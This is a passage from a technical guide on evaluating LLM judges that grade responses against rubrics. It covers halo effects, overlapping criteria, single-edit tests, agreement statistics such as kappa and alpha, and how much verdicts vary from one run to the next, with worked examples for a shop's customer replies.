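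That second possibility is the halo effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike documented in human ratings in 1920. Rao and Callison-Burch cite his work as one of their reasons for judging criteria one at a time.

A high correlation between two criteria doesn't prove a halo effect, because good responses are often good in several ways. A simple model shows the difference. Let a response's score on criterion $i$ be

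$$s_i = t_i + h + e_i$$

where $t_i$ is the response's real quality on that criterion, $h$ is the pull of the rater's general impression and $e_i$ is random error. If the impression and the errors are unrelated to real quality and to each other, then for two different criteria

$$\text{cov}(s_i, s_j) = \text{cov}(t_i, t_j) + \text{var}(h)$$

The first term on the right is the real connection. For example, a model that knows a subject well tends to write about it both accurately and completely. The second term is the halo. A table of correlations shows only the two combined, so a designer needs other evidence to separate them, such as other raters' scores for the same responses or pairs of responses that differ in a single quality.

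Random error lowers the correlation between criteria because it adds to the variation in each score without adding to the covariance. If a judge's clarity scores were random, clarity would appear independent of every other criterion. A low correlation is therefore evidence that two criteria measure different things only if the scores are also repeatable.

### Two criteria with a correlation of 0.943

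Wang and colleagues had at least three people score each of the 21,362 responses in HelpSteer2. The table shows how closely the scores on each criterion followed the helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2 and in the original HelpSteer. The last column is weighted kappa, a measure of agreement between annotators that is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance.

| Criterion | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Agreement between annotators, HelpSteer2 |
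|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 | 0.793 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 | 0.427 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 | 0.548 |

Helpfulness and correctness scores in HelpSteer2 have a correlation of 0.943, which means they share 89% of their variance. A response's correctness score can be predicted from its helpfulness score with a typical error of about 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

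Much of this overlap comes from the definitions, since HelpSteer's correctness criterion covers completeness as well as truth. Wang and colleagues think the correlation rose from 0.853 because nearly all the newer responses were coherent, so factual errors had more effect on how helpful a response was.

Shared errors probably contributed too. Suppose each published score averages three annotators, whose errors on one criterion are unrelated to their errors on the other. With agreement of 0.79, the averages would have a reliability of about 0.92, and the correlation between helpfulness and correctness couldn't exceed that even if they were the same quality. The actual correlation is slightly higher, though the calculation is rough because the 0.79 is a kappa, which isn't quite the same as a correlation. A halo effect could produce shared errors, since an annotator with a poor general impression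 of a response would lower both scores. So could a factual mistake, such as believing that a true statement is false.

Whether to keep both criteria depends on what the scores are used for. For ranking responses, one criterion is nearly enough. If the two scores vary equally, each has a correlation of 0.986 with their average, so ranking by either score alone would give almost the same order as ranking by the average. For finding faults, the 11% of the variation that the scores don't share may be what matters, because it reflects cases such as responses that are correct but unhelpful. A designer can check by reading the responses on which the two scores differ by two points or more. If the differences correspond to something visible in the text, both criteria are worth keeping. If nobody can explain the differences, they are probably noise.

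A lower correlation is also not always good evidence that two criteria measure different qualities. Coherence's correlation with helpfulness fell from 0.635 to 0.498, although its definition hardly changed. Coherence scores averaged 3.64 out of 4, so they varied little, and annotators agreed about coherence much less than about helpfulness. Both of these can lower a correlation. The evidence that verbosity is a separate quality is stronger, because annotators agreed about it moderately well and it still had almost no correlation with helpfulness. One reason may be that a high verbosity score is neither praise nor criticism, so an annotator who likes a response has no reason to raise or lower it.

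### Counting independent qualities

Effective dimensionality turns a whole table of correlations into one number. The calculation replaces the $k$ criterion scores with $k$ new combinations of them that have no correlation with one another. Each combination accounts for an amount of the total variation, called an eigenvalue and written $\lambda_i$. One common definition is

$$D = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

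If every combination carries the same amount, $D$ equals $k$. If one combination carries everything, $D$ equals 1.

The formula becomes simpler when all the criteria vary equally and every pair has the same correlation $\rho$. One eigenvalue is then $1+(k-1)\rho$, and each of the others is $1-\rho$. This gives

$$D = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho^2}$$

which for four criteria is $4/(1+3\rho^2)$.

Roy and colleagues use a different definition. They convert the eigenvalues into shares $p_i$ that add up to 1, and calculate

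$$D' = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

This version counts minor combinations more generously, as the figures for four equally correlated criteria show:

| Correlation between every pair | $D$ | $D'$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 | 2.93 |
| 0.8 | 1.37 | 1.80 |
| 0.93 | 1.11 | 1.30 |

Roy and colleagues count three independent qualities among AgentEval's four criteria (helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and relevance) on UltraFeedback. If the criteria all vary equally and every pair is equally correlated, a $D'$ of 3 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.48, and the other definition would give 2.4 for the same scores. Counts from two papers are therefore directly comparable only if both use the same formula.

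The other counts are 4 out of 4 for Inverse Constitutional AI, 7 out of 9 for CritiQ, 10 out of 20 for Auto-Rubric and 18 out of 25 for AutoRule. PReMISE's own list of 20 criteria had an effective dimensionality of 15 before the preference filter and 11 after it. Accuracy at predicting preferences rose after the filter, so removing independent qualities can help when they are irrelevant or misleading.

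Effective dimensionality can also be high because criteria seldom apply, like Auto-Rubric's, and so have little opportunity to correlate with others. Random scores raise it too. It is best at identifying lists whose criteria measure fewer different things than their number suggests, and a designer shouldn't try to maximise it.

Hard questions can make the count too low. If every assistant struggles with questions about damaged parcels, all four scores will fall together there, even if the judge separates the criteria well. The shop can reduce this by collecting several replies to each question and subtracting the question's average from each score before calculating the correlations.

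### Verdicts that the criterion scores don't explain

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested four judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena. Each judge compared a response with one from a baseline model on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. It then considered how much each criterion should count for the subject and gave an overall verdict on a five-step scale. The judge did all this in a single call and was instructed not to mix the criteria.

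The rank correlation between criteria, averaged over the four judges, was above 0.93 for most pairs. If it were exactly 0.93 for every pair, the first formula above would give five criteria an effective dimensionality of 1.12.

Feuer and colleagues also asked whether the overall verdicts followed from the criterion scores. They call this schematic adherence, and measure it with a regression:

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

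Here $o_i$ is the overall verdict in comparison $i$, $f_{ij}$ is the score on criterion $j$, and the $\beta_j$ are whatever weights predict the verdicts best. The last term, $\varepsilon_i$, is the part of the verdict that the scores don't predict. If $\hat{o}_i$ is the predicted verdict and $\bar{o}$ the average verdict, adherence is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (o_i - \hat{o}_i)^2}{\sum_i (o_i - \bar{o})^2}$$

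The result ranges from 0, where the scores predict nothing about the verdicts, to 1, where they predict every verdict exactly. A second version of the regression adds squares and products of the scores, in case a judge combines them in a more complex way, and the higher of the two results counts. These terms explained only two to four percentage points more.

| Judge | Variation in the verdict that the scores leave unexplained |
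|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

The ranges cover two different groups of models under test.

A halo effect alone can't produce both results, because if one general impression determined all six answers, the verdict would be easy to predict from any of the criteria. DeepSeek's verdicts must have depended heavily on something besides its criterion scores. That could be a quality missing from the list or noise. Some of the noise may come from the software, which recorded "no preference" whenever it couldn't find an answer in the judge's output.

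Changing weights are another possible cause, and the prompt explicitly allowed them. Suppose a judge follows only accuracy on half the questions and only clarity on the other half, and that the two scores are uncorrelated and equally variable. The best regression gives each a weight of one half and explains only 50% of the variation, even though the judge never departed from its criteria. The effect shrinks as the two scores become more correlated. With a correlation of 0.93 between accuracy and clarity, the same regression would explain more than 96%. If the correlations were that high in single comparisons, changing weights can't account for DeepSeek's result.

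Correlations between single verdicts may have been lower, because averages over many comparisons usually correlate more strongly. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper that used the same benchmark and five criteria, shows how strong correlations between averages can be. It compared the overall scores of whole models with their scores on each criterion. Averaged over four judges, the correlation was 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness. The near-perfect correlation for style doesn't establish that style decided the verdicts, because models with better style may also have been better in other ways.

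In the 2025 paper, the criteria explained about 74% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts. When Feuer and colleagues converted those verdicts into Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns wins and losses into a ranking, the criteria explained almost all the variation in the ratings. Averaging can therefore make a leaderboard look orderly even when many of the individual verdicts behind it are hard to explain.

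These judges date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. The method is still useful because it requires no human labels. A designer can also run every comparison twice to find out what the unexplained part is. If it changes between runs, it is noise; otherwise, the judge is probably applying a criterion that isn't on the list.

### Judges and trained essay raters

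Human raters show halo effects too, so it makes sense to compare LLM judges with them. Sunkavalli (2026) did this for student essays in *LLM Judges as Raters*, fixing the hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. One set had 977 Portuguese essays, which 12 judges scored on the five competencies of Brazil's national secondary-school exam. A second set had English essays from four tasks, each with scores from two trained raters.

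The raw correlations between sub-scores looked similar for the judges (0.48 to 0.79) and the trained human raters (0.54 to 0.74). Sunkavalli points out that these figures mostly reflect real ability, since a student who organises an essay well often has good grammar too. The audit therefore tries to remove the effect of ability. It uses a statistical model to predict each score from the essay's general quality, the rater's severity and the criterion's difficulty, then subtracts the prediction from the actual score to get a residual. If a rater's residuals on different criteria still rise and fall together, that is evidence of halo.

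In the planned comparison, the residual correlation averaged 0.264 for model judges and 0.148 for trained human raters. The difference of 0.116 just exceeded the planned margin of 0.10. But the model judges scored Portuguese essays on one set of criteria and the human raters scored English essays on another, so the comparison can't separate differences between raters from differences between tasks.

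Sunkavalli then had 11 of the judges score two sets of the English essays on the same criteria as the trained raters, and the result reversed:

| Essay set | Judges, range | Judges, median | The two trained raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set. This is better evidence than the original comparison because the judges and human raters did the same task. However, Sunkavalli added the check after seeing the first result and considers the question unresolved until someone repeats the test with the analysis fixed in advance.

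The measure also depends on which raters the statistical model includes. The same human raters had residual correlations between 0.00 and 0.26 when the model included only people, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when it also included judges. This is likely because 11 of the 13 raters in the joint model were judges, so their scores largely determined the estimate of each essay's general quality. If a person thought an essay was better than the judges did, all of that person's residuals for it would be positive, and the disagreement would look like halo.

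Matching trained essay raters isn't necessarily good enough for the shop, since those raters may have had a considerable halo effect themselves. Comparing judges with each other is more useful. On the Portuguese essays, the residual correlation was 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, so the choice of judge can matter a great deal.

### Edits that should change only one score

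A more direct test is to change one quality of a response and see which scores change. The rest of the response stays the same, so if scores on other criteria also change, the reason can't be that good responses tend to be good in several ways.

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* that GPT-3.5's scores on SummEval's four criteria were much more strongly correlated with one another than the experts' scores for the same summaries were. GPT-3.5's scores for one criterion also sometimes matched the experts' scores for a different criterion better than their scores for the same criterion.

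To find out why, Hu and colleagues collected definitions from about 300 papers and reduced them to 11 criteria, grouping narrow ones such as grammar under broad ones such as readability. They designed 18 kinds of edit, each aimed at one narrow criterion. GPT-4 applied the edits to 1,000 texts, and 40 people checked a sample to confirm which criteria each edit should affect. One of the texts summarises a chat in which Josh hears that other tablet brands are better than Apple. An edit that introduces a conflicting fact makes the summary say that Apple is the best brand, which is wrong but still grammatical.

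The table gives the average number of points that GPT-3.5 took off for three of the edits.

| Edit | Grammar | Coherence | No contradiction of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.22 |
| Conflicting fact | 2.78 | 2.91 | 3.68 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

GPT-3.5 penalised spelling mistakes mostly under grammar, so its scores separated the criteria to some extent. But a conflicting fact lowered every score, including the one for grammar. Putting the sentences in the wrong order should have lowered the coherence score, but it barely changed any score. Correlations alone wouldn't have shown whether the model was confusing criteria, as with the conflicting fact, or missing a fault, as with the sentence order.

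GPT-4 was better at detecting the intended faults but worse at keeping the unrelated scores unchanged. The confusion also persisted when Hu and colleagues removed the criterion from the prompt, which suggests that errors of grammar and fact strongly affected these models' scores whatever they were grading.

*Style Outweighs Substance* reports a similar experiment that edited one model's responses and measured the change in its overall score. Changing an important fact in each response lowered the score by 13%, making the responses as short as possible lowered it by 63%, and rewriting them in an irritating, sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. The edits differed in size, since sarcasm affects every sentence and the factual edit changed one claim. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, also had no reference answer to check that claim against. Even so, a score that falls seven times as much for sarcasm as for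 a false statement is a poor guide to accuracy.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, give the single-edit test a formal definition. Let $J(x)$ be the judge's verdict on text $x$ and $T(x)$ the edited text. The test has two measures:

$$S = P\big(J(x) = J(T(x))\big) \text{ for edits that should not matter}$$

$$R = P\big(J(x) \neq J(T(x))\big) \text{ for edits that should}$$

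$S$ is the judge's invariance and $R$ its sensitivity. A judge needs both, since it could be perfectly invariant but have no sensitivity if it gave every text the same verdict, or perfectly sensitive but have no invariance if it changed its verdict after any edit. Chen and colleagues prove that neither measure places a limit on the other, so training judges to ignore length or layout may not make them any better at noticing real faults.

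Researchers tested seven judges on whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Human annotators decided which edits changed the correct verdict. Average invariance was 0.945, but sensitivity was only 0.319, so the judges kept the same verdict after about two thirds of the edits that should have changed it. Part of this low sensitivity could come from how the researchers obtained the verdicts. They asked the judges for a graded score and applied their own cutoff, so a score that moved slightly without crossing the cutoff counted as no change.

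The same experiment shows that one criterion can contain two qualities. Some edits made a claim cover more cases, for instance by changing "in this basin" to "in all basins". Others made the claim more confident without changing its coverage, by removing "may" or adding "substantially". Sensitivity was about 12 percentage points higher for wider coverage than for greater confidence, and it was higher for all seven judges. A designer who scores only "overclaiming" would not see that judges miss added confidence more often than added coverage.

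### What a judge's activations contain

A judge's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text, may contain information that distinguishes two qualities even when its scores don't. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, looked for this kind of information by training probes, which are small classifiers, to predict people's preferences from the activations of 50 open-weight judges.

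On LLMBar, a benchmark where the response that looks better is worse, the judges' verdicts agreed with people 45.6% of the time, while the probes agreed 84.6% of the time. Always choosing the shorter response would have scored 79.9%, so the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features. The probes then reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The models therefore contained some information about quality that their verdicts did not reflect.

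The study offers limited help with overlapping criteria. It examines overall preferences, and its probes had no advantage on two tasks in which the judge scored a single response against a rubric. A probe also shows only that information is present in the activations, and the judge may not have used it. Testing whether a judge represents accuracy and clarity separately would require a probe for each, trained on responses that are good on one and bad on the other.

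### Merging, rewriting or separating the criteria

Merging the two criteria is the easiest remedy. It leaves fewer scores to collect and stops one quality from counting twice in the grade, but it also hides the rare responses on which the criteria differ. If relevance and clarity always move together, the shop loses little by combining them. It should keep accuracy separate from helpfulness even if their correlation is high, because an accuracy gate has to catch replies that seem helpful but are false.

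Rewriting the definitions is worth the effort when their wording overlaps, as it does for HelpSteer's helpfulness and correctness. It may help less when the definitions are already distinct. Hu and colleagues tried five versions of each criterion, from a bare name to a full description with score levels, and the judges behaved almost the same with all of them. The scores were somewhat more alike with the bare names. Telling the judge to consider only the stated criterion, or asking it to check its own score afterwards, brought small and unreliable improvements. These were older models, so a designer should repeat the test before giving up on better wording.

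Scoring each criterion in a separate call can reduce the halo effect at a moderate extra cost. When Sunkavalli tried this with six inexpensive judges on 125 of the Portuguese essays, the median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases for five of the six judges. Feuer and colleagues found that scoring criteria one at a time changed the scores considerably but not the ranking of models, so a designer who only wants a ranking may gain nothing. Judges can also still confuse criteria when they score them separately. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, judges scored one criterion at a time and still lowered the grammar score for a conflicting fact.

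The shop can use single edits to decide which of these remedies it needs. It could start with 40 good replies to questions like the one about the headphones and make five edited copies of each, which gives 240 replies to score. A person should check every edit, because an added sentence can easily make a reply harder to follow as well as less relevant. The average changes might look like these invented figures:

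| Edit | Helpfulness | Accuracy | Relevance | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a few words with synonyms | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Change "free repair" to "repair for a £20 fee" | −1.6 | −2.0 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Delete the instructions for starting the repair | −1.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Add the rule about sale items | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Join everything into one long sentence | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −1.7 |

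The first row shows how much the scores move when nothing important has changed. The second row shows that the false fee affected helpfulness as well as accuracy. It should lower only accuracy, because the judge is supposed to grade helpfulness as if every statement were true, so the shop should try grading each criterion in a separate call or defining helpfulness more clearly. In the fourth row, adding an irrelevant rule had no more effect on relevance than replacing words with synonyms did, so separating relevance from the other criteria wouldn't help. The judge first needs an anchor that shows what an irrelevant sentence looks like. If the score still doesn't move, the shop may as well drop relevance.

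## Testing whether the grades repeat and match human judgment

Even if a judge scores clarity separately from accuracy, readers may disagree with its clarity scores. The judge may also give the same reply different scores if it grades that reply twice. The shop should test each criterion for both problems before relying on the grades.

The test starts with a random sample of real replies, which shows how the judge handles ordinary traffic. The sample may contain few bad replies, so the shop should add some that it suspects are faulty and record which it added. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) describes a check on 250 replies, 50 from each fifth of the score range. This guarantees some low scores, but it also tends to raise correlations, because very good and very bad replies are easy to rank.

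At least three people then grade every reply on every criterion. They use the same definitions and anchors as the judge, and they don't see the judge's scores or each other's. In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, four people instead read GPT-5-mini's judgments and rated how appropriate they were. That is quicker, but someone who has just read a plausible grade is likely to accept it.

The shop next measures how well the people agree with one another on each criterion, then how well the judge agrees with them. If people can't agree about clarity, there is no settled answer to compare the judge's grades with.

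A crude grader makes a useful baseline. Chen and colleagues tested models that compared pairs of responses using only the surface form of the text. These models reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public collections, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. A judge that matches two thirds of the MT-Bench votes may therefore be responding only to style and length.

### Agreement beyond chance

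Suppose a person and the judge each decide whether 100 replies are clear enough to send:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Person passes | 84 | 6 |
| Person fails | 8 | 2 |

They agree on 86 replies, which sounds good. But the person passes 90% of the replies and the judge 92%, so they would agree on most of them even if both decided at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

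Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each label. In this case $p_e = 0.90 \times 0.92 + 0.10 \times 0.08 = 0.836$, so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.86 - 0.836}{1 - 0.836} \approx 0.15$$

which is only slightly better than chance. A judge that passed every reply would agree with the person 90% of the time and have a kappa of 0.

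The most useful figure for the shop may be a simpler one, the share of faulty replies that the judge catches. The person failed ten replies, and the judge caught two of them, or 20%. With only ten failures, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 51%, so the sample needs extra faulty replies.

Krippendorff's alpha does a similar job for any number of graders, and it copes with missing grades. It compares disagreements:

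$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected after shuffling all the grades among the replies. In the example, the graders disagree on 14% of replies and shuffled grades would disagree on 16.5%, so alpha is also about 0.15. The two measures can differ slightly because kappa uses each grader's own pass rate and alpha pools them.

For scores from 1 to 5, alpha can count large disagreements more heavily. With squared differences, a 1 against a 5 counts 16 times as much as a 4 against a 5. Weighted kappa similarly gives partial credit for near misses. A rank correlation, such as the one Huynh and colleagues used, doesn't measure how strict a judge is overall. If a judge scores every reply one point too high, its scores will correlate perfectly in rank with people's scores, but a gate at 3 will pass replies that deserve a 2.

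By convention, researchers often look for an alpha of at least 0.80. A low value can be misleading when nearly every reply passes, because a handful of disagreements can then push alpha or kappa close to zero. When all graders pass everything, both measures are undefined. It makes sense to report raw agreement, a chance-corrected figure and the number of replies with each label.

Raw agreement and kappa also have to cover the same items to be comparable. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, raw agreement with people ranged from 79% to 85%, and kappa from 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement of about one third, but at that rate 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Their raw figures leave out comparisons that people called a tie, which probably explains much of the difference.

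Their results also show why the shop can't choose a judge from a leaderboard. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench, where the labels record preferences, but the 20th-highest on JudgeBench, where the labels record which response is correct.

### Some criteria are harder to agree on

Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, asked 12 people with a software background to grade 24 explanations of why a program failed, three for each of eight bugs. Each person passed or failed every explanation on four criteria. Three models then graded the same explanations. The agreement column in the table gives the average for the three models, and the kappas are calculated from the published agreement and pass rates.

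| Criterion | Human pass rate | Judges' raw agreement with people | Kappa, range over judges | Explanations on which all 12 people agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 91.0% | 86.2% | 0.06 to 0.16 | 10 |
| Gives a clear causal chain | 78.1% | 74.3% | −0.02 to 0.01 | 4 |
| Suggests usable next steps | 90.3% | 87.5% | 0.00 to 0.13 | 9 |
| Is brief | 58.3% | 57.9% | −0.01 to 0.07 | 0 |

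Brevity has by far the lowest raw agreement. People also rated it the hardest criterion to apply, and they did not agree unanimously on any explanation. Porbeck and colleagues conclude that the judges are a reliable proxy for people on the other three criteria but need calibration on brevity.

The kappas don't support the first half of that conclusion. A judge that passed every response would have beaten the average agreement on all four criteria. Grok-4.1-fast did pass every response on usable next steps, so its 90.3% agreement on that criterion is the same as the human pass rate.

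The problem is largely due to the sample. The published voting figures imply that, for each of the 24 explanations, at least half of the people gave a pass on each of the first three criteria. The sample had no explanation that most people considered bad, so the study couldn't show whether the judges would catch one.

Porbeck and colleagues also tested the scores by giving the explanations to a model that tried to fix the bugs. When DeepSeek-V3.2 had three kinds of debugging information, it fixed 89% of cases with explanations from the top-scoring quarter and 34% with those from the bottom quarter. Without an explanation, it fixed 50%. Higher total scores therefore went with more useful explanations, although easy bugs may lead to both better explanations and more successful repairs. The shop could similarly check whether customers who receive high-scoring replies write back less often about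 the same problem.

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, compared six judges with one another on six yes/no criteria. One set of prompts asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people. The other concerned violence, crime and similar subjects. These are the results for English:

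| Criterion | Advice and decisions: alpha | Raw agreement | Violence and crime: alpha | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.40 | 99.8% | 0.90 | 95.5% |
| Explanation | 0.54 | 77.1% | 0.52 | 77.2% |
| Helpfulness | 0.19 | 90.1% | 0.78 | 90.2% |
| Warnings | 0.13 | 82.2% | 0.52 | 80.6% |
| Safety | −0.04 | 73.8% | 0.60 | 92.0% |
| Cultural sensitivity | 0.19 | 85.4% | 0.03 | 53.8% |

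Judgments were generally more consistent on criteria that depend on something visible in the text. Judges could usually tell whether a response refused or gave an explanation, but they agreed much less about cultural sensitivity. Consistency also depended on the type of prompt. Helpfulness had almost the same raw agreement on both sets of prompts, but its alpha was 0.19 on one and 0.78 on the other. Responses to violent prompts were mostly refusals, so agreement about their helpfulness probably reflects agreement about refusal.

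Judges hardly agreed about warnings on the advice prompts, even though warnings are visible in the text. The definition may be part of the reason. Vishnubhotla and colleagues describe the question once as whether the response gives any warnings and once as whether it gives enough, and how many are enough is a matter of opinion.

Safety is a clearer case of one word with two meanings. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice responses unsafe, on the grounds that a model shouldn't give such advice at all, while the other judges mostly passed them. Somebody has to decide whether giving financial advice counts as unsafe and put that in the definition, since replacing the judge wouldn't settle the question.

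The study has no human labels, so it can't show which judges were right. Judges that share a mistake would also agree with one another.

### When people disagree with one another

If three people score the same reply 2, 4 and 5 for clarity, averaging the scores hides a disagreement that the shop may be able to resolve. The shop should ask each person why they chose their score. One may have had a first-time buyer in mind and another a regular customer, in which case the shop can clarify the instructions by specifying which customer to consider.

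Some disagreements will remain because people want different things. Many customers like a two-line answer, and others find it rude. The shop can decide whose view counts, such as that of first-time buyers, or keep the distribution of grades, since a single label can hide the difference between a reply that seven of 12 people pass and one that all 12 pass. If people stay this divided on a criterion, it shouldn't be used as a gate or to decide a close comparison, but the shop can still publish its average.

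Such splits also complicate comparisons between judges and people. If 12 people split seven to five, two of them picked at random agree 47% of the time, while a judge that votes with the majority agrees with one of them picked at random 58% of the time. The judge therefore appears to outperform people even though it has only predicted the more popular answer.

People and judges can also have trouble with different cases. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, studied the 1,600 SummEval summaries with ratings from eight people and 17 open models, none larger than 14 billion parameters. For each group, they predicted the ratings with a model like the one in Sunkavalli's essay study:

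$$\ln\frac{P(\text{score } c+1)}{P(\text{score } c)} = \theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - \tau_c$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the quality of the summary, $\rho_r$ is how strict the rater is, $\delta_d$ is how strictly raters apply the criterion, and $\tau_c$ is how hard it is to move up from score $c$. The researchers called a case hard when the actual ratings were far from the predicted ones. A poor summary is easy to judge in this sense if everyone gives it the low score the model predicts.

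The human raters' and model judges' estimates of quality had a rank correlation of 0.37, but their estimates of hardness for each summary and criterion had a correlation of only 0.09. Restricting the comparison to the three expert raters and the seven larger judges raised the correlation for quality to 0.69 but left the one for hardness at 0.09. Noise may explain part of the low correlation for hardness, since each human estimate of it rests on at most eight ratings.

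The difference was greatest for coherence and for consistency, which requires checking the summary's facts against the article. With each group's own median as the cutoff for "hard", 75% of the consistency cases were hard for the judges and 51% were hard for people. For coherence, 35% were hard for the judges and 57% were hard for people.

Disagreement among judges is therefore a poor guide to where people would disagree. If the shop sends a human reviewer only the replies its judges disagree on, it will miss others that people find difficult. Cong and colleagues also tried to predict which cases would be easy for people and hard for judges from features such as length, digits and negations, but did only modestly better than chance. The study used small judge models and a single collection of summaries, so the shop should look for its own pattern. Until it finds one, a random sample for human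 review is safer than one based on judge disagreement.

### Running the same judge twice

A judge may give different verdicts on identical input, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's output. Test–retest disagreement is the share of verdicts that change when the judge grades the same input again.

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) used 500 prompts from Arena-Hard v2.0, each with one fixed response from GPT-4.1 mini and one from o3-mini. GPT-4.1 judged each pair in both orders, and the average of the two verdicts determined whether GPT-4.1 mini won, lost or tied.

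Yorke used eight sets of instructions, one for each combination of three choices. The judge followed either Arena-Hard's usual criteria or criteria that put accuracy first. It either reasoned before its verdict or gave only the verdict. The instructions either described the task as coding assistance or didn't. Yorke ran the default setup three times and each of the others twice, all on the same day with the same version of the model.

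The default setup gave GPT-4.1 mini similar overall scores in three runs (52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100), but on average 21.2% of the prompts had a different outcome between any two runs. These changes mostly cancelled out. Of the 105 prompts that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini.

This matters for measuring the effect of new criteria. Outcomes under the accuracy-first criteria differed from those under the default on 26.9% of prompts, but many of these would have changed anyway. Yorke therefore subtracts the average disagreement of the two setups with themselves:

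$$\text{excess} = F(c, c_0) - \frac{F_c + F_{c_0}}{2}$$

$F(c, c_0)$ is the share of outcomes that differ between the new setup $c$ and the default $c_0$, and $F_c$ and $F_{c_0}$ are each setup's test–retest disagreement. For the accuracy-first setup, subtracting the average test–retest disagreement from $F(c, c_0)$ gives 26.9 minus the average of 19.3 and 21.2, or about 6.7 percentage points. If the new criteria made no difference, this result would be about zero.

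| Change from the default | Change in overall score | Outcomes that differ | Disagreement with itself | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task description added | +0.5 | 23.3% | 17.7% | 3.8 |
| Accuracy first | −0.5 | 26.9% | 19.3% | 6.7 |
| Verdict only | −4.1 | 41.6% | 5.6% | 28.2 |
| Accuracy first, verdict only | −4.0 | 46.6% | 2.0% | 35.0 |

The excess understates small, widespread effects, so it isn't a count of the prompts that the new criteria affected. Suppose a prompt has only two possible outcomes, and GPT-4.1 mini wins it with probability $p$ under one setup and $q$ under the other. The expected excess for that prompt is $(p-q)^2$, so a shift from 50% to 70% gives an expected excess of only four points. An excess of 6.7 points could come from complete reversals on 6.7% of prompts, or from a shift of 26 percentage points on every prompt.

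Choosing between the usual criteria and ones that put accuracy first hardly mattered for the overall comparison of these two models, but it did matter for individual labels. If the shop uses verdicts as preference labels, or wants a list of replies that got worse after an update, it will collect many verdicts that another run would reverse or turn into ties. A crowded leaderboard can also be unstable. The three default runs ranked GPT-4.1 mini 11th, seventh and 11th among 28 models.

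Low test–retest disagreement isn't always a good sign. The verdict-only setup changed just 5.6% of its outcomes on a rerun, but it called a tie on 43.5% of prompts, compared with 18.5% for the default. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992 but favoured one position in about 69% of comparisons.

The 21.2% figure is probably higher than it would be in most evaluations. Yorke chose two models with nearly equal published scores, so many prompts were close. Yorke also counted a tie in one order and a slight preference in the other as a win. Treating those cases as ties lowers the figure to 19.3%. Yorke also cites a study by Ayyagari in which four judges changed between 0.13% and 9.7% of their verdicts. The study had no human labels, so it measures how often verdicts change, not which version is right.

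Verdicts change between runs mostly in close cases. When a separate run had given an exact tie, 43.4% of outcomes changed on a rerun, compared with about 5% when it had given one response a clear win. A team that needs labels could discard close verdicts, or rerun those comparisons and take the majority. If a response wins in 80% of runs, two single runs disagree 32% of the time, while two majority votes of five runs each disagree only 11% of the time. Rerunning doesn't help when a response wins half the time, so it makes sense to label that comparison a tie.

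The item response theory study tested another kind of stability by making small changes to the prompt's wording. The shop also needs to rerun the original prompt, because otherwise it can't tell how much of the difference in grades came from the wording.

### Changing the judge model

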